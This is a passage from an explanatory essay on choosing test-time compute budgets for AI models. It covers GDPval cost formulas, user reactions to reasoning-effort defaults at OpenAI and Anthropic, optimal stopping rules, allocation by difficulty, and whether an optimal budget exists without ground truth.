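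A win-rate target also treats all losses alike. In *GDPval*, experts re-examined deliverables by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, and most often judged them acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic". A larger budget that eliminated the catastrophic failures might hardly change the win rate.

### Pricing quality by the human work it saves

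When a person would otherwise do the task, that person's time can supply the price. *GDPval* considers a professional who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. Let M be the cost of the model's attempt, R the cost of the review, H the cost of doing the task by hand, and w the model's win rate against a professional, which serves as the chance that the reviewer is satisfied. The expected cost is

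M + R + (1 − w) × H.

On average, H was $361 and R was $86. If the professional instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected cost is (M + R) / w. This is the cost per correct solution from *Cost-of-Pass*, with the cost of human review added to each attempt and a reviewer judging the attempts instead of an answer key. The table applies both formulas to the paper's averages.

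| Model | Win rate | Compute per attempt | One attempt, then redo | Repeat until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

Doing the work by hand cost $361. Using GPT-4o cost more, because each attempt cost $86 to review and the professional rejected most of them. The professional has to accept about 24% of a model's attempts for the savings to cover the cost of review.

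The formula also gives the dollar value of an improvement. Each percentage point of win rate saves 1% of $361, or $3.61 a task. A prompt that told GPT-5 to render its files as images and check them for errors raised its win rate by 5 points. That is worth about $18 a task, more than 20 times the compute cost of a deliverable. At professional wages, even a small real improvement justifies a lot of computation, so whether the answers have improved at all matters much more than the exact value of a point.

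These models are now old. In later *GDPval* results, the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. If a reviewer accepted 74% of its work and compute stayed cheap, the expected cost would be about $180, nearly half of it for the review. Using compute to make deliverables easier to check might then save more money than using it to make them better.

The estimate has errors in both directions. It includes the cost of a complete redo whenever the model loses, though many losing deliverables were usable and others may need only a small repair. But it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses. With GPT-5's figures, up to 1.8% of deliverables would be catastrophic. If the reviewer missed one in ten of these and each cost $10,000, the expected loss could reach $18 a task, which would cancel the gain from the better prompt.

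METR describes a more general version that compares an AI agent's whole curve with a person's. For each amount spent on the agent, an evaluator finds how much a person would have to be paid to reach the same score, then subtracts the amount spent on the agent. The best budget is the one with the largest difference.

This removes the problem in the first table. Relabeling the scores without changing their order changes the labels on the agent's work and the person's work together, so the difference in dollars stays the same. A perfect ranking is therefore enough to set a budget if it also includes human work of known cost. The method assumes that somebody would have paid for the human work, since a report that would take an analyst a week isn't worth a week's wages if nobody would have commissioned it.

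### What users accept or pay for

Companies that sell AI products already set budgets for open-ended requests and adjust them in response to users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company shortened the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings in January because users preferred faster responses, and made another small cut to one of them in February after testing.

OpenAI also tried choosing the budget for its users, with a router that sent some questions to slower reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the router raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI later dropped it for those users. A source told reporters that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to reply.

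Programmers reacted in the opposite way. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that medium effort had done only slightly worse in internal tests and was much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users left it on medium. In April, Anthropic called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff" and restored the higher default.

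Users' complaints here conflicted with their settings. Most users were on medium effort, but this doesn't show that they were happy with it, because many may never have changed the default. Fortune (2026) reported that subscribers to the Pro versions of two other Claude products couldn't change theirs.

Inferring a budget from users' behaviour assumes that they can tell how good an answer is and that they pay for the compute it uses. Users notice a delay at once but may never notice that a legal citation is wrong. Subscribers don't pay for each token, so they have little reason to save compute until they reach a usage limit. The number of daily users measures what the company gains, which may differ from what its users gain. A better test would be to assign budgets at random and record how much people edit the answers, whether they come back with the same problem, and how much they will pay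 for the larger budget.

### Stopping rules

The rules so far set one budget in advance for a whole class of requests. A stopping rule decides during each request whether to draw another sample. In the Pandora's box problem, a classic model of search, a person pays c to open a box and see the prize inside, may open as many boxes as they like, and keeps one prize. When all the boxes are alike, the best policy is to find the threshold τ at which

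E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where v is the prize in the next box, and to stop at the first prize worth at least τ. At the threshold, the expected improvement from one more box equals the cost of opening it.

Suppose a model's answers have normally distributed scores with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and each sample costs $0.01. If a point is worth $0.10, the threshold is 7.9 and the system draws about five samples on average. If a point is worth $0.30, the threshold rises to 8.4 and the average to about 13 samples. The value of a point matters as much here as in the first table.

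Kalayci and colleagues adapt this model to best-of-N. A reward model's scores run much higher on some prompts than on others, so they judge each answer against a benchmark for its own prompt, the estimated 99th percentile of the scores that the model's answers would get. An answer that reaches the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1. One that falls short by a gap of g has an acceptance rate of

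2 / (1 + e^g),

or 0.54 for a gap of 1. The value of an answer is its acceptance rate times the value of an accepted answer. The rule then needs only one price, the ratio between the cost of a sample and that value. For buyers who can't name it, a variant stops at a target acceptance rate, such as 0.9.

In tests on 200 prompts with four models and two reward models, the rule came close to or beat the best fixed N in nearly all cases, without being given that N in advance. With the same average compute, it beat best-of-N in more than 54% of comparisons for most of the compute penalties tested.

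However, the formula puts different prompts on one scale only by assumption. It gives full value to a model's best answers on every prompt, even when all its answers to that prompt are bad. Kalayci and colleagues interpret the acceptance rate as roughly the chance that a user would accept the answer, but they didn't test this with users.

### Allocation by difficulty

A system that handles many requests can also move compute from easy ones to hard ones. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) does this without training a separate model to predict difficulty. In each round, the method draws a few answers to every open request and scores them. It then closes any request with an answer that scores above a threshold γ and uses the freed compute on the rest. Compared with spreading the same budget evenly, this raised performance by up to 11 percentage points on each of three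 benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

Zuo and Zhu assume a sufficiently accurate scorer, which a mathematics benchmark with an answer key provides. With a judge model and an open-ended task, their method would stop too early on any request where the judge overrates a bad answer, and keep using compute on requests where its scores are too low. If a judge rarely scores poems above 7 but often gives summaries a 9, a threshold of 8 would send most of the compute to poems, whether or not they need it. Like other ways of dividing a budget, the method takes the total as given.

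In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), a language model reads the answers collected so far and either requests another independent attempt or stops and writes a final answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised accuracy on very difficult exam questions from 48% for a single attempt to 56%, at a cost of $1.59 per question.

Someone still has to tell the model how much evidence is enough. Qin and colleagues treat this as an adjustable setting with three levels. In a version that could choose among several models, moving from medium to high multiplied the cost by 1.5 to 1.8 on three of four benchmarks, and accuracy never fell. Similarly, Fortune describes Anthropic's "adaptive thinking", which lets Claude decide how much to reason about a task, but the company still chose the default effort level.

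Stopping rules and allocation by difficulty act on the score of each answer, so one overrated answer can end the search and go to the user. Setting the budget by a plateau or a win-rate target relies on averages instead. Averaging reduces the effect of noise in the scores, but it doesn't remove a bias that changes with the budget.

| Rule | Main assumption | Needs a trustworthy reward? |
|---|---|---|
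| Stop at a plateau | The chosen slope reflects what a gain is worth | Yes, on average at each budget |
| Reach a target win rate | The baseline and target are right, and margins don't matter | Yes, on average at each budget |
| Price the human work saved | Someone would have paid for the work, and reviewers catch bad answers | No, if experts decide what to accept |
| Observe users | Users notice quality and bear the costs | No |
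| Optimal stopping | Score differences have a known value | Yes, for every answer |
| Allocate by difficulty | One threshold means the same on every request | Yes, for every answer |

### Reporting a range of budgets

An evaluator who is unsure about the scores or how much a point is worth can calculate the best budget under each plausible combination and report the resulting budgets. Suppose the curve in the first table shows the first judge's scores. A second judge, using the same written scale, gives 6.9, 7.2, 7.5, 7.8 and 7.9. Human labels also suggest that the first judge may overrate answers from larger budgets, in which case the true scores would be 7.0, 7.35, 7.6, 7.7 and 7.7. The evaluator considers three possible values for a point: $0.10, $0.30, or $0.10 up to a score of 7.5 and $0.60 above it.

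| Scores | $0.10 a point | $0.30 a point | Steeper above 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Second judge | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| First judge, corrected for its errors | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Budgets of 1, 2 and 16 samples aren't best in any of the nine combinations, so the evaluator can report a range of 4 to 8. An evaluator who has to pick one budget should pick 8, even without knowing which combination is correct, because 8 never loses more than 3 cents a request compared with the best budget, while 4 can lose 14 cents.

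The calculation should also account for the limited number of prompts. The evaluator can resample the prompts many times, recompute the whole table each time, and report how often each budget comes out best.

The evaluator can also use a range like this to decide what to find out next. In the example, the best budget depends mostly on the price, so the evaluator should ask the buyer about it before paying for more labels. In other cases the judge's errors matter more. The section on checking judges described a judge whose pass rate rose from 60% to 63%, when the true rate could have risen by five points or not at all. If each additional good memo saves $361 of a lawyer's time, the larger budget is worth $18 a memo if the true rate rose by five points and nothing if it didn't rise. Labeling memos produced with the larger budget could help determine which is true, but asking the buyer about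 prices would not.

When the surviving budgets range from one sample to hundreds, and any choice could be a serious mistake, the evaluator should report that the evidence doesn't determine a budget. Averaging these budgets would hide this, and the average might not be a good budget under any of the assumptions.

### Whether an optimum exists without ground truth

An optimal test-time budget can sometimes be defined without ground truth, contrary to the claim at the end of the first section, although that claim is close to true for some requests.

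The case that no optimal budget exists is strongest for a request like "write a poem about my grandmother", where better measurement would not help to find one. An optimal budget has to maximize some function, and nobody has supplied one. The person asking may not know whether they prefer a funny poem or a sad one until they have read both. An evaluator can adopt a standard and calculate the best budget for it, but an equally defensible standard may give a different budget. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank the poems, the rescaling example shows that any budget could still be optimal, and circular preferences can make a ranking impossible.

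This argument proves that a budget requires a standard and a value scale. Neither is ground truth, and an answer key supplies only the standard. In the first section's example with a perfect checker, the best number of samples ranged from 8 to 21, depending on what a right answer was worth. A budget can sometimes be set even when the standard is unsettled. If no plausible reader would prefer the best of 16 poems to the first one, a single sample is the best budget under every standard. The claim holds for personal and creative requests where extra compute changes the result and the people concerned have no standard they would accept.

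In most professional work, by contrast, the value of an output can be defined. A law firm can define the value of a memo as the cost of the work it saves, and count the memo as good if the firm's senior lawyers would send it unchanged. The model, the lawyers and their wages then determine the best budget, even before anyone estimates it. The lack of an answer key affects only how well the firm can estimate that budget. The same applies to medical advice and research reports, wherever the relevant experts broadly share a standard. If they don't, each standard has its own best budget, and someone has to choose which standard to use.

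The estimate can still be too imprecise to use. In the earlier example, 200 human labels and a judge model gave a pass rate with a margin of error of ±5.5 points. At $3.61 a point, that is about ±$20 a task, far more than the compute is likely to cost. A firm could be certain that a best budget exists without knowing whether it is $1 or $10.

On a third view, a company can set a budget without judging output quality. Businesses already decide how much to spend on advertising or staff training without ground truth for what makes a good advertisement. Here, a company can assign requests to budgets at random and compare total costs, including compute, staff time, refunds and lost customers. This ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well for tasks that come in large numbers and have quick, measurable results, such as customer support and product descriptions.

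Comparing budgets by their total costs takes a lot of data when the tasks vary. The value of the tasks in *GDPval* had a standard deviation of about $600. If total costs varied that much between requests, a company would need roughly 17,000 requests at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of $18 per request. Adjusting for the expected size of each task would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. But a small law firm would still struggle to collect enough memos. The outcome of a treatment plan may come too late to guide the budget, and catastrophic mistakes may be too rare. In those cases, the firm or hospital has to go back to asking experts which answers are good.
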